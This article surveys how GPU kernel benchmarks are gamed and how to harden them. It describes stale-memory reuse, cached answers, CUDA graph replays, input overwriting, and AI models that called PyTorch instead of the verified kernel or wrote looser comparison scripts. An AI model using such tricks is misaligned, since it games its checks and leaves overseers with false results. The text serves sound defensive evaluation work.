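Several projects have reported this problem. METR removed one result by hand because the kernel was far too fast, and believes that `torch.empty` had reused the memory holding the reference's answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common forms of reward hacking. While training Kevin, Baronio and colleagues found that a kernel could pass after correctly computing only part of the output. Such a kernel is harder to notice because doing, say, two thirds of the work does not make it suspiciously fast. Sakana AI admitted to a related problem in February 2025. In a statement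 quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

### Four kinds of carried-over state

| Kind | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale output | Old data in the memory the candidate uses for its output | An empty kernel returns the reference's answer |
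| Saved answers | An output the candidate stored during an earlier call | A kernel computes once and returns the same result in every timed run |
| Overwritten inputs | Changes the candidate made to the input tensors | ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero |
| Hidden state | Values a network keeps from one call to the next | A recurrent network continues from where the last call ended |

Most defences work against only one or two of these:

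| Defence | Stale output | Saved answers | Overwritten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate before the reference | stops reuse of the current answer | no effect | can make it worse |
| Keep the reference's output allocated | stops reuse of that tensor | no effect | no effect |
| Fill free memory with NaN or another marker | exposes unwritten cells, if the candidate gets the filled memory | no effect | no effect |
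| New values in every trial | exposes answers left from earlier trials | exposes them, if the harness checks the output | no effect |
| New buffers in every trial | no effect | defeats only answers saved by address | protects later runs but doesn't report the change |
| Compare inputs with saved copies | no effect | no effect | exposes any change in value |
| Check outputs from the timed runs | exposes skipped work, if the old data is wrong | exposes them, if the values are new | no effect |

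None of the seven resets the hidden state of a recurrent network, which usually requires a change to the benchmark problem itself.

### Keeping old answers out of the output

Baronio and colleagues fixed their harness by running the candidate before the reference, so there is no reference answer yet for the candidate to pick up. Tam and colleagues instead keep the reference's output allocated until the comparison is complete, so the candidate can't receive that memory.

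Both methods protect against only one tensor, the reference's current output. Keeping that output allocated doesn't protect against temporary tensors. For example, if the reference copies its result in the last step, the original result is left in free memory. Under either method, free memory may also hold outputs from earlier trials. These are usually wrong for the new inputs, but they can pass the check when a problem's correct output hardly varies.

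Filling memory with a marker value is more thorough. Before running the candidate, the harness creates a tensor of the output's size, fills it with NaN and deletes it. The candidate's `torch.empty` will probably receive that block, and any cell the kernel fails to write will still be NaN. The faulty matrix multiplication would return 784 NaNs. But the allocator may choose a different block, so filling several blocks is safer, as is having the harness supply the output tensor if the interface allows it.

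Zero is a poor choice of marker. *Racer* describes a kernel in the Triton-distributed library that creates an output cell with `torch.empty` and adds each block's partial sum to it, but never sets the cell to zero first. If two blocks contribute 3 and 4, the result depends on what the cell held before:

| Cell before the run | Cell after the run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | passes |
| 7, left by the reference | 14 | fails |
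| NaN | NaN | fails |

Running every trial in a new process would still miss this fault if the process's memory happened to start as zeros. Zeros also pass as correct on KernelBench's softmax problem, so filling memory with zeros could make an empty kernel look correct there.

NaN can't serve as a marker in integer outputs, and a comparison rule that accepts matching NaNs will accept an unwritten cell where the correct answer is NaN. Running the kernel twice, with the output filled beforehand with a different marker each time, such as 1,000 and then −1,000, solves both problems. If a cell still holds that run's marker after both runs, the kernel never wrote to it.

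The alternative, requiring every kernel to clear its own output, would slow down correct kernels. Clearing the output of KernelBench's ReLU problem means writing 6.4 gigabytes, which takes at least 1.3 milliseconds on an H200, while the ReLU itself takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. The harness can clear the output outside the timed part of the run.

### Answers saved from an earlier call

Saved answers mostly threaten the speed measurement, since a kernel can do the work once and skip it in the timed runs.

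*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this. The benchmark has 235 problems taken from real AI models, and NVIDIA's AI agents tried to write the fastest kernel for each. Some submissions stored the result under the memory address of the input and copied it back during timing. Others skipped the computation after the first successful check. One used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay. The recording pass filled the output with the right answer, but the replays did no work and left that answer in place. Lin and colleagues found 67 submissions (1.6%) that reused cached output.

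The next table shows how three kinds of caching kernel would perform under different timing procedures. "No gain" means the kernel still has to do the computation.

| Timed runs use | Finds the answer by input address | Finds the answer by checking a few input values | Always returns the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old buffers, old values | undetected | undetected | undetected |
| New buffers, old values | no gain | undetected | undetected |
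| Old buffers, new values, outputs unchecked | undetected | no gain | undetected |
| Old buffers, new values, outputs checked | caught | no gain | caught |
| New buffers, new values, outputs checked | no gain | no gain | caught |

Putting old values at new addresses isn't enough, because the saved answer is still correct and passes any comparison. It also isn't enough to use new values only in the correctness trial, since reusing them for all the timed runs recreates the case in the first row of the table.

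Checking every timed run is often impractical. Storing 100 outputs of the ReLU problem would take 644 gigabytes, and a B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory. Checking a few randomly chosen runs usually catches a kernel that gains much speed by cheating. If a kernel skips the work in half of its runs, it looks about twice as fast, and five random checks miss the cheating only 3% of the time. If it skips the work in a tenth of its runs, five checks miss the cheating 59% of the time, but the kernel looks only about 11% faster. The kernel must be unable to detect which runs the harness will check, and the harness should copy each output it will check before the next run, because some kernels write every result to the same buffer.

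A saved answer takes up as much memory as the output, so high memory use can be a clue that a kernel has saved one. It is a weaker clue and proves little on its own, because Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

### Inputs that the kernel overwrites

Given the input (−2, 3), the in-place ReLU that Li and colleagues discuss correctly returns (0, 3), but it also overwrites the input tensor with those values.

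Comparing outputs can't reveal that a ReLU has overwritten its input, even when the input is negative. The order in which the two programs run doesn't matter either, because applying ReLU a second time has no effect. The error appears when other code uses the input again. For example, many networks compute x + relu(x), which is −2 for an input of −2. If the ReLU runs in place first, x becomes 0 and the sum is 0.

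A harness can catch this by copying each input before the call and comparing the copy with the tensor afterward. The comparison can be exact because rounding should not affect a tensor that the kernel should only read. The input must contain negative numbers to expose the change, and KernelBench's standard ReLU inputs contain none. Li and colleagues check both the inputs and the returned values after each call. Whether a change counts as a fault depends on the input contract, because some programs deliberately use in-place operations to save memory.

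Overwriting can also corrupt the reference's answer. Suppose a matrix multiplication kernel sets both input matrices to zero and returns zeros. If the reference then reads the same matrices, it also returns zeros, and the outputs match. This can happen only when the candidate runs first, the order Baronio and colleagues adopted to guard against stale output. Their fix is therefore safe only if the reference gets its own copy of the inputs.

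Numerical settings can carry over in the same way. A candidate that runs first could turn on a lower-precision mode that also applies to the reference. Tam and colleagues' harness records such settings and restores them before timing the reference.

### The tests in KernelBench's pull request 82

KernelBench's pull request 82 added tests with kernels written to cheat. One creates its output with `torch.empty` and never writes to it. Another sets its inputs to zero and returns zeros. Both run on the benchmark's first problem, a square matrix multiplication, with five correctness trials. The test fails if the harness accepts the kernel. A third kernel moves its work to a separate CUDA stream (a queue of GPU work) to escape the timer.

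These tests are useful because they warn the maintainers if a later change reopens a known hole. But the pull request doesn't make the harness clear memory. If the harness rejects the empty kernel on one problem, that shows only that the kernel's output memory didn't happen to contain the right answer already. The result could differ with another shape, or with a reference that leaves more temporary tensors behind. Filling the memory with a marker value first would make the test depend much less on luck.

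The pull request also makes the harness print a warning when a kernel is more than 10 times as fast as the reference, but the warning doesn't change the correctness verdict. The accompanying guide calls any speedup above 2× highly unlikely, yet a kernel could skip work and run up to 10 times as fast as the reference without triggering the warning.

The code that times the reference for this warning draws one set of inputs and reuses it for every run. This is harmless for a trusted reference, but a candidate timed this way could return a saved answer. A later version of KernelBench's guide describes an additional checker that searches the source code for suspicious patterns, with more runtime checks still planned. Searching for `torch.empty` would not help, because correct kernels use it too.

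### Hidden state in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Some of KernelBench's original problems also kept this state between calls. A simple example is a network that computes

h_new = 0.5·h_old + x

and returns h_new. If the state starts at 0 and the input is always 1, successive calls return 1, 1.5 and 1.75. A harness that calls the reference once to warm up and then compares it with a new candidate gets 1.5 from the reference and 1 from the candidate. It would reject a correct kernel. If the harness instead creates both models anew for each trial, the state is always 0, and a kernel that ignores it passes.

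Stanford Scaling Intelligence, like METR before it, made the initial state an input, doing so for all simple recurrent, LSTM and GRU problems in KernelBench v0.1. The networks now also return the final state. In the example, with an initial state of 2 and an input of 1, the correct answer is 2, but a kernel that ignores the state returns 1. The test can therefore catch the fault on the first call, and the result no longer depends on the number of earlier calls.

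Making the initial state an input doesn't ensure that it affects the output, which is why the LSTM kernel in Zhang and colleagues' audit could pass without using it. In the simple example, an initial state of 2 contributes 1 to the output after one step but only about 0.002 after ten. Testing a sequence of one or two steps would easily catch the fault.

Other networks store values that a harness can't simply turn into inputs. Batch normalization, for example, keeps running averages during training and uses them later. *Racer* found a kernel that overestimates the variance by 2ε before updating its running statistics. Li and colleagues rightly compare this kind of stored state after each call, but with an ε of 0.00001 the error is 0.00002, which is smaller than their absolute tolerance of 0.0001 for FP32.

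### What SOL-ExecBench adopted

When Lin and colleagues published SOL-ExecBench in March 2026, they had already changed the harness in response to what their agents did. In total, they flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking of some kind. These safeguards deal with carried-over state:

- The harness copies the input tensors before every timed run, so a kernel that overwrites its inputs can't affect the next run.
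- A special allocator moves the tensors by 256 bytes each time within one large buffer. This changes every address at almost no cost in memory, since 50 timed runs move the data by less than 13 kilobytes.
- Separate code prepares the reference's outputs and sends them to the process that runs the candidate. The reference's temporary tensors therefore don't end up in the candidate's supply of free memory.
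- Every submission runs in its own process, so its saved data can't reach later submissions.
- The correctness check uses several trials with random inputs and rejects an output of all zeros when the reference's output is not trivial.

The copied inputs have new addresses but the same values. This defeats a cache that uses addresses, the type Lin and colleagues describe most fully, but not a kernel that identifies inputs by their values or always returns its last answer. Running several correctness trials catches a kernel that stops doing the computation after the first trial, but not one that stops only after all the trials are over. To catch less obvious caching, the harness relies on an AI model that reads the code before it runs. Comparing outputs from the timed runs would catch such kernels without recognizing the trick in the code, provided the inputs also had new values, but Lin and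 colleagues don't mention doing this.

*CANN Bench* makes new inputs and varied addresses optional. Its main requirements are a valid output and evidence that the submitted kernel accounts for the measured time. A kernel that copies a saved answer could meet both requirements if the inputs stay the same, so new inputs would be a better default.

### Hashing all memory

Most harnesses check only the tensor the kernel returns, so they can miss writes outside it. *Racer* describes a library kernel that writes 4,096 results even when its output has room for 64. The 64 values that fit are correct, and the other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A harness that supplies the output tensor can place a marker pattern after it and check whether the pattern is intact after the kernel runs.

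*RESOLVE*, published in October 2026, runs a kernel several times on the same input and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all memory after each run. If the hashes differ, the kernel has left different data somewhere, even if the returned tensor looks right. The comparison needs no tolerance. It would reject correct kernels that add numbers in a varying order, but only one of the 100 kernels tested used the kind of floating-point addition that causes this.

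Repeated runs can expose the kernel that doesn't set its output cell to zero. If the runs share that cell, it holds 7 after the first run, 14 after the second and 21 after the third. But repeated runs can miss a cell that the kernel never writes, because it can hold the same old number after every run. They also miss an in-place ReLU overwriting its input if the harness restores that input before each run, because the memory then ends up the same every time. *RESOLVE* also compares each kernel's memory with that of a simplified version written by an AI agent. The agent has to reproduce the original's results exactly, so its version may overwrite the input too. Marker fills and saved copies of the inputs are still necessary to catch unwritten cells and overwritten inputs.

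*RESOLVE* also counts how often a kernel reads or writes memory. Among its 100 candidates, all written by GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted by KernelBench's own tests, two made no memory accesses. One was for hardtanh and the other for ELU, an activation function that changes only negative numbers. They may have passed without stale memory, because both functions leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, so returning such inputs would be enough. A count of zero identifies an empty kernel whatever its output contains.

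## How well different test suites catch faults, and how often they reject correct code

A test suite can err by accepting a faulty kernel or rejecting a correct one. Recall is the share of known faults that the suite catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct kernels that it rejects. Both are needed to judge a suite, because one that rejects every kernel has perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

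To measure recall, researchers need faulty kernels, which they often make by mutation testing. They change one small thing in a correct kernel, such as turning a plus into a minus or deleting a barrier, and see whether the suite rejects the result. Some of these altered kernels (mutants) still compute the right answer, so researchers have to exclude those before calculating recall. To measure false alarms, they run the same suite on correct kernels, called controls.

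### Seven ways of choosing inputs

In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar compared seven strategies on ten kernels with planted faults and 16 controls. Sarkar ran every kernel eight times with each strategy, so each strategy had 80 runs on faulty kernels and 128 on controls. The tolerances stayed the same throughout.

| Strategy | What it changes | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
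| Regular shapes | Sizes of 128, 256 and 512 only | 64% | 0% |
| Default | Mixed sizes, values from −10 to 10 | 71% | 0% |
| FP32 only | Default, in one dtype | 74% | 0% |
| FP16 only | Default, in one dtype | 74% | 2% |
| Boundary shapes | Sizes of 1, 3 and 7 only | 78% | 0% |
| Injected NaN | Replaces 5% of values with NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Adversarial values | Mixes zeros, tiny, large and non-finite numbers | 99% | 94% |

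The percentages in the table count runs, not kernels. They understate the differences between strategies because every strategy caught five of the ten faults in every run. Those five faults, including a GELU kernel that drops the factor of 0.5, give wrong answers on nearly any input and account for 40 of the 80 runs. In the other 40, regular shapes caught the fault 11 times (28%), the default mix 17 times (43%) and boundary shapes 22 times (55%).

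Two of the harder faults are in softmax kernels with a faulty tail mask, which lets padding at the end of a row affect the result. Regular shapes caught neither fault in any run. Boundary shapes caught one in all eight runs and the other in five.

Boundary shapes did worse than the default mix on attention. In two of eight runs, they caught a kernel that omits the division by √D, compared with four for the default mix. This is probably because √D is close to 1 when D is small. The totals imply that boundary shapes caught the faulty flash-attention kernel only once, compared with three times for the default mix. That kernel processes its input in blocks and fails to rescale its running total when a later block contains a larger maximum, so an input that fits in one block can't reveal the fault. A suite should therefore include both small and larger sizes.

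### Why the adversarial test rejected correct kernels

Almost all the false alarms came from the harness's rule of rejecting any output that contains NaN, even where the reference returns NaN too.

The same rule inflates the recall of the adversarial test. The test caught the five harder faults in 39 of 40 runs, but the harness also rejects 94% of runs on correct kernels, so it would reject about 38 of 40 runs even if there were no faults. Sarkar acknowledges that real detections can't be separated from these automatic rejections in the data.

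At the measured rates, one adversarial run on each of 1,000 kernels, 100 of them faulty, would flag 99 faulty kernels and about 844 correct ones. Only about one in ten flagged kernels would be faulty, almost the same share as among all 1,000.

Sarkar recommends using boundary shapes to accept or reject kernels, and using adversarial values only on kernels that have already failed or that a person is reviewing. More tests on a failed kernel may help explain its fault, but they can't find faults in kernels that passed. Sarkar's proposed fix of accepting matching NaNs would make the adversarial values useful for all kernels.

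The zeros in the false-alarm column are encouraging, but they come from only 16 controls.

### More than ten thousand planted faults

Du and colleagues used mutation testing on a much larger scale. They wrote 124 rules for altering code and applied them to correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench problems, which produced 10,303 mutants. To compile so many, they used NVIDIA's runtime compiler, which took 84 milliseconds per mutant instead of about 200 seconds with PyTorch's usual method. The mutants fell into four groups:

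| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 1,594 |
| Duplicated another mutant or changed nothing | 456 |
| Gave no wrong answer on any input the researchers tried | 869 |
| Gave a wrong answer on at least one input | 7,384 |

They calculated recall only on the last group. KernelBench's five random draws missed 16.9% of it. Some of the 869 unresolved mutants may also be faulty. If all of them were, the share missed would rise to 25.7%.

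The misses were not spread evenly:

| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants | Missed by five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds instead of subtracting | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Reads along the wrong axis | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Returns the last of several tied maxima instead of the first | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skips the last block | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Removes a barrier | 400 | 27.8% |
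| Precision | Adds up in FP16 | 271 | 78.6% |

The overall figure depends on how many mutants of each kind the rules produce. Arithmetic faults make up 45% of the pool and are the easiest to catch. If all six kinds counted equally, five draws would miss about 28% of faults. Nobody knows the right weights because nobody knows how often AI models make each kind of mistake.

The 78.6% miss rate for precision faults overstates the problem, because most of the misses come from a single rule that rounds the output to FP16 before storing it. Five draws missed 169 of the 183 mutants made by this rule. Rounding to FP16 changes an ordinary number by at most 0.05%, and KernelBench set its tolerance of 0.01 partly to allow lower precision. The rounding causes a serious error when an output exceeds 65,504, the largest FP16 number. Without this rule, five draws would miss half of the precision faults and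 15% of all faults.

To avoid false alarms, Du and colleagues also counted an input as evidence against a mutant only if the original, correct kernel passed on that input. With this check, they found that a fuzzer (a program that generates varied random inputs) they had modelled on Sarkar's rejected correct kernels 107 times, although it caught 86.2% of the faults in a slightly larger pool.

We can't conclude much about Sarkar's own tool from those rejections, because Du and colleagues rebuilt the fuzzer from the paper's description and let the size of the values range over six orders of magnitude, whereas Sarkar's default values lie between −10 and 10. They had made a similar mistake with the hidden tests from Zhang and colleagues. With their first guess at the inputs, those tests also rejected correct kernels, and they corrected the inputs once they had the real settings.

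### Telling an AI model what to test

To see what helps an AI model write good tests, Du and colleagues chose 1,154 mutants that had passed KernelBench's ordinary inputs. They then varied what the model knew about the faults:

| Source of the inputs | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Random fuzzer, no AI model | 21.6% |
| Model told that tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| Model given the kinds of fault and safe input sizes | 61.0% |
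| Model shown examples of the altered code | 57.3% |

Giving the model a general description of likely faults worked about as well as showing it some of the actual faults. Du and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to write inputs that were too specific. But the model wrote more sets of inputs per problem when it had the general description, so some of that prompt's lead over the other two may come from the extra attempts.

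Anyone maintaining a harness could write the general description once and reuse it for every kernel, without planting new faults each time. The harness would still have to run a correct kernel on each new input, because 6% of the sets written from that description rejected a correct kernel.

### Faults inside whole networks

A test can detect a fault early in a network only if the fault's effect persists through all the later layers. Du and colleagues planted faults in 48 of KernelBench's whole network architectures, and five ordinary draws missed at least 17.3% of them. Results varied widely between architectures. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90% of the mutants passed, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which has many normalization layers and branches. Both percentages include mutants that may be harmless.

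Tests also missed faults in the first half of a network slightly more often than faults near the end. Testing each layer's kernel separately avoids this problem, but a fused kernel that computes several layers at once may not expose intermediate results for checking.

Planted faults only stand in for the mistakes AI models make. To check how realistic the faults are, Du and colleagues had a model write optimized kernels for 60 problems. Three kernels failed: one did not compile, one crashed on an unguarded memory access, and one gave wrong values. The last two resemble planted faults, but two examples are too few to show that the planted set is realistic. The rules for planting faults also can't create ones that require two separate changes or that involve tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix multiplication.

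### KernelMutate's tests on 838 released kernels

In KernelMutate, Li and colleagues used planted faults to choose tests for kernels that other projects had released. They planted 1,646 faults in 90 CUDA kernels and recorded which tests exposed each kind of fault. For a new kernel, their software searches the source code for places where such faults could occur, such as barriers and bounds checks. It uses up to 70% of its budget on tests that exposed similar faults before, and the rest on general tests.

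Li and colleagues compared this source-guided suite with a fixed full suite, which combines 21 ways of choosing values with tests of lower-precision dtypes and memory layout. Each suite calls a kernel at most 32 times, and 24 of those calls can count against the kernel.

Their planted faults give a second estimate of what random inputs miss. Five random draws missed 77 of the 616 mutants that some test could distinguish from the original kernel, or 12.5%. Another 450 mutants passed all the tests and may be faulty. If all of them are, the draws missed 49%. The range of 12.5% to 49% is much wider than the 16.9% to 25.7% from Du and colleagues, mainly because the search left more mutants unresolved.

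The 838 released kernels came from CUDA-L1, Sakana AI and KernelBench's published samples, and all had passed their own projects' tests. Five random draws rejected 177 of them, accepted 548 and couldn't reach a verdict on 113. The next table shows what each set of tests found and what it cost:

| Tests | Flagged, of 838 | FP32 failures among the 548 | GPU-hours per 1,000 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
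| Five random draws | 177 | 0 | 24.7 |
| 32 random draws | 179 | 3 | 87.0 |
| Varied values | 289 | 113 | 112.0 |
| Boundary values | 309 | 132 | 114.4 |
| Lower-precision dtypes | 682 | 0 | 23.7 |
| Full suite | 692 | 136 | 77.7 |
| Source-guided suite | 692 | 120 | 57.5 |

The boundary values here are zeros, extreme magnitudes and unusual values at the edge of a tensor, not boundary shapes. Li and colleagues kept each kernel's recorded shape in all the tests that counted, so even the full suite could miss faults like those in Sarkar's softmax kernels.

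Not all of the 692 flagged kernels are faulty. Of the 548 kernels that passed five draws, 362 failed only in FP16 or BF16, and 359 of those could not run on inputs in these formats. Flagging these 362 kernels is a false alarm for someone who needs only FP32. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the publishers had promised support for FP16 or BF16.

The 136 kernels with FP32 failures, about a quarter of the 548, are more worrying. For 95 of them, the only failures were finite values outside the tolerance. Some may still be correct. When Li and colleagues ran the full suite on Sarkar's 16 controls, it flagged seven, always on inputs close to overflow. They didn't determine whether these were real errors, and it is unclear how many of the 136 kernels failed for the same reason.

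### What the extra tests cost

On average, the full suite took about 280 seconds of GPU time per kernel, and the source-guided suite took about 207 seconds, which is 26% less. Five random draws took about 89 seconds, more than half of it for the first call. That call probably includes compiling and loading the kernel, which every test requires.

These figures depend partly on when a test stops. Li and colleagues stopped counting for a kernel after its first failure. This makes the figures for the lower-precision tests look low, because most kernels reject the first FP16 tensor. On kernels that supported FP16 and BF16, the same tests would run to the end and their figures would be higher.

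The source-guided suite flagged the same 692 kernels as the full suite, but for 16 of the 548 accepted kernels it found only lower-precision failures where the full suite had found FP32 ones. Someone testing for FP32 alone would miss those 16. The boundary-value tests did better on this measure, finding 132 of the 136 failures, and didn't require searching the source code.

Li and colleagues also found that boundary values and lower-precision tests together flagged the same 692 kernels as the full suite, so they don't claim that knowledge of planted faults improved detection. A project with limited time could reasonably start with boundary values, then add boundary shapes, and test other dtypes only if its users need them.

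Test inputs can't reveal faults in code that never runs, so a harness should confirm that the submitted kernel ran. One released kernel for MobileNetV1, an image-recognition network, passed 24 tests in the full suite even though its program never called its custom CUDA function and used only PyTorch's standard layers. When Li and colleagues connected the custom function, it returned a tensor with three dimensions instead of four, and the next layer raised an error.

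### Why every strategy caught Sarkar's ten faults

Li and colleagues ran eleven strategies on Sarkar's ten faulty kernels, and each caught all ten. This seems to contradict Sarkar's results, in which recall ranged from 64% to 99%.

Most of the difference comes from what each study counts. Sarkar counts runs, so a fault that appears in two of eight runs has a recall of 25%. Li and colleagues count kernels, and a single failure is enough. Sarkar's results look very different when counted their way:

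| Strategy | Failed runs, of 80 | Kernels that failed at least once, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular shapes | 51 | 7 or 8 |
| Default | 57 | 10 |
| Boundary shapes | 62 | 10 |
| Adversarial values | 79 | 10 |

Counting kernels is more useful for deciding whether to accept a kernel, because a harness normally rejects a kernel after any failure. Counting runs shows how many times a strategy needs to be repeated. For example, a fault that appears in a quarter of runs has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in eight runs.

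Repetition can't fully explain the 100% results, because a faulty softmax mask has no effect when every row fills its block. Li and colleagues' version of the experiment must therefore have included sizes that leave part of a block empty, even for the strategy with five ordinary draws. Because all eleven strategies scored 100%, the experiment can't show which is best at finding faults.

The test strategies differed in how often they raised false alarms. Seven flagged none of the 16 controls, the source-guided suite flagged two, and the full suite and the boundary-value tests flagged seven each. The source-guided suite completed fewer tests than the full suite, which may partly explain why it raised fewer false alarms.

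False alarms add up over repeated runs, as detections do. With Sarkar's FP16 strategy, 2% of runs on controls failed. All three failures were on one of the 16 control kernels, so a harness that rejected any kernel after one failure would have rejected 6% of the controls.

### The 31-point gap on KernelBench's single operations

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) gives an earlier estimate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. If 80% of a system's kernels had appeared correct, for example, the true share would have been 49%.

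They took three AI-written kernels for each single-operation problem and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all the kernels Lange and colleagues had generated. The faults were mistakes an AI system had made, rather than planted ones. Because the tests targeted weaknesses found in the code, they are harder to pass than general random inputs.

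The estimate depends heavily on what the kernels had to support. Zhu and colleagues criticize KernelBench for not varying tensor shapes and memory layouts, although its shapes are fixed by design. The 31 points don't separate kernels that fail only at other sizes from those that give wrong answers at the original size.

The paper's example also raises doubts about the hand-checking. A layer normalization kernel supposedly reads uninitialized memory when a block has more threads than the row has elements. But in the printed code, every thread first stores its partial sum, which is zero if it had no elements to process, so the later additions read valid numbers. The code would lose part of the sum if the number of threads were not a power of two, but that is a different fault. Running the tests on known correct kernels would have shown whether mistakes like this led to false alarms, but the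 paper doesn't report such a check.

### Is testing fundamentally inadequate?

Martínez and Sorensen call testing "fundamentally inadequate" and want every AI-written kernel to have a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a computer has checked step by step.

A kernel's author who wants to deceive the harness can hide a fault from tests. For example, a kernel could compute softmax correctly unless the first two FP32 numbers in its input match a secret pair, one of about 18 quintillion possible pairs. No practical number of tests would find the fault. A person reading the code might find it, but AI systems can write code faster than people can read it.

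The argument is weaker when applied to honest mistakes. Most of Martínez and Sorensen's evidence about faulty kernels comes from KernelBench's softmax problem, whose test is so weak that it accepts an output of all zeros. Better inputs fix that test. Du and colleagues caught almost 95% of held-out faults with two chosen inputs per problem, although that figure leaves out faults that none of their inputs could reveal.

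Proving kernels correct is now practical too. Martínez and Sorensen produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation problems using Kuiper, a framework for writing GPU programs together with their proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote almost all of the code.

In Kuiper, a matrix multiplication kernel begins with a statement that each output cell must hold the product of the right row and column when the kernel finishes. Inside the loop, the AI model adds an invariant, a statement that remains true after every step. In this case, it is that the running total equals the sum of the products so far. The verifier checks that each line of code preserves the invariant and that the threads together cover the whole output. A kernel that launched too few blocks and left cells unwritten would fail this check, so no one would have to guess which test size exposes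 the fault.

The AI models wrote a kernel, ran KernelBench's ordinary tests on it, and attempted the proof only after it passed. Testing takes much less effort than proof, so it remains a good way to discard broken kernels early.

### What a verified kernel can still get wrong

Most of these proofs show that a kernel approximates the right answer in real-number arithmetic, but don't bound the rounding error. Martínez and Sorensen's left-to-right matrix-vector multiplication meets this standard despite its large rounding error, which KernelBench's test, not the proof, revealed. Switching to Kahan summation required no change to the specification.

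The same gap would affect normalization kernels that use the one-pass variance formula. The formula is correct for real numbers, so a proof of this kind should accept it. Such a proof also doesn't show how the kernel handles NaN or infinity, which aren't real numbers.

Martínez and Sorensen report 14 kernels with the stronger guarantee of exact equality in their main text, but they mark 22 in their appendix, including sigmoid and GELU. Computers can only approximate the exponential in sigmoid, so "exact" presumably means the kernel matches a formula built from the same approximate functions.

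A proof can also miss faults that its specification allows. The published specification for mean squared error guarantees that the kernel returns approximately the right loss and leaves the targets unchanged, but it allows the kernel to overwrite the predictions. A comment in the code confirms that the kernel does this. PyTorch's version changes neither tensor. A test that compares the inputs before and after the call would catch the overwrite.

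The AI models wrote both the kernels and the specifications, so a person had to review the specifications. They are easier to review than optimized GPU code because they are short and several kernels can share one. But a reviewer can still miss a detail such as the overwritten predictions or a target applied to a row instead of a column.

Martínez and Sorensen also list parts that they did not prove:

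- Small programs on the CPU connect the verified kernels to KernelBench.
- Kuiper accepts a few technical lemmas without proof.
- Errors in the verifier, in the translation to CUDA, or in NVIDIA's compiler could invalidate a proof.
- The proofs don't cover speed, and most of the kernels are slower than they could be.

Early in the project, the AI models still cheated. They repeatedly submitted programs that called PyTorch or bypassed the verified kernel, so the proofs did not cover the code that ran. Some also wrote their own comparison scripts with looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned these tricks, searched the code for unproved assumptions and reviewed every solution.

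### Proofs for existing CUDA code

Kuiper requires the author to write the kernel in Kuiper's own language. Other systems try to verify ordinary GPU code, which is harder but closer to what a harness receives. Their results aren't directly comparable with Kuiper's 100 out of 100, because an author using Kuiper can design the code to be easy to prove correct.

*ProofWright* (2025) describes AI agents that annotate CUDA kernels and pass them to existing verification tools. On KernelBench's single operations, this approach proved memory and thread safety for up to 74% of the kernels, but equivalence to the reference for only 14%. A safe kernel doesn't read outside its tensors or let threads interfere with one another, but it can still compute the wrong function.

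Volta, the tool in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), works on PTX, the low-level code that NVIDIA's compiler produces. It derives a formula for each output element and checks whether two kernels' formulas are equal. Knowing the tensor sizes keeps these formulas manageable, but a result for one size may not hold for another. Volta also can't yet handle asynchronous operations, which many fast kernels use to load data while they compute.

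By November 2026, researchers had applied such proofs to production code. *LARK* (Constantinides and Cheng, 2026) used AI agents to divide kernels into segments and prove each one in Lean, a widely used proof checker. It verified nine of ten kernels sampled from popular software for running language models, and found a new data race in the tenth. A data race occurs when threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. Whether it causes a wrong answer can depend on timing, so even a well-chosen input may not reveal it. Like Volta, LARK assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't bound rounding error.

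Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, reason directly about FP32 numbers. They tested their system on 30 KernelBench problems. A fixed program translates both the PyTorch code and the CUDA code into Lean, so the result doesn't depend on an AI model translating them faithfully. The proofs treat functions such as the exponential as unknowns and assume that PyTorch and the kernel use identical versions. That assumption is reasonable if both call the same library on the same GPU, but it can fail if the PyTorch code runs on the CPU.

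Working with FP32 closes part of the rounding gap but can make correct kernels impossible to verify. Sigmoid, for example, has two standard formulas:

e^x / (1 + e^x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The two formulas are equal for real numbers, but rounding can make their FP32 results differ slightly. Browne and colleagues' system can't prove that a kernel using one formula matches a reference using the other. A harness that required such a proof would reject an accurate kernel for a harmless difference in the last digit. A proof over real numbers would accept both formulas, but it would miss that the first one fails for an input of 100, where the exponential overflows in FP32 and the kernel returns NaN instead of 1.
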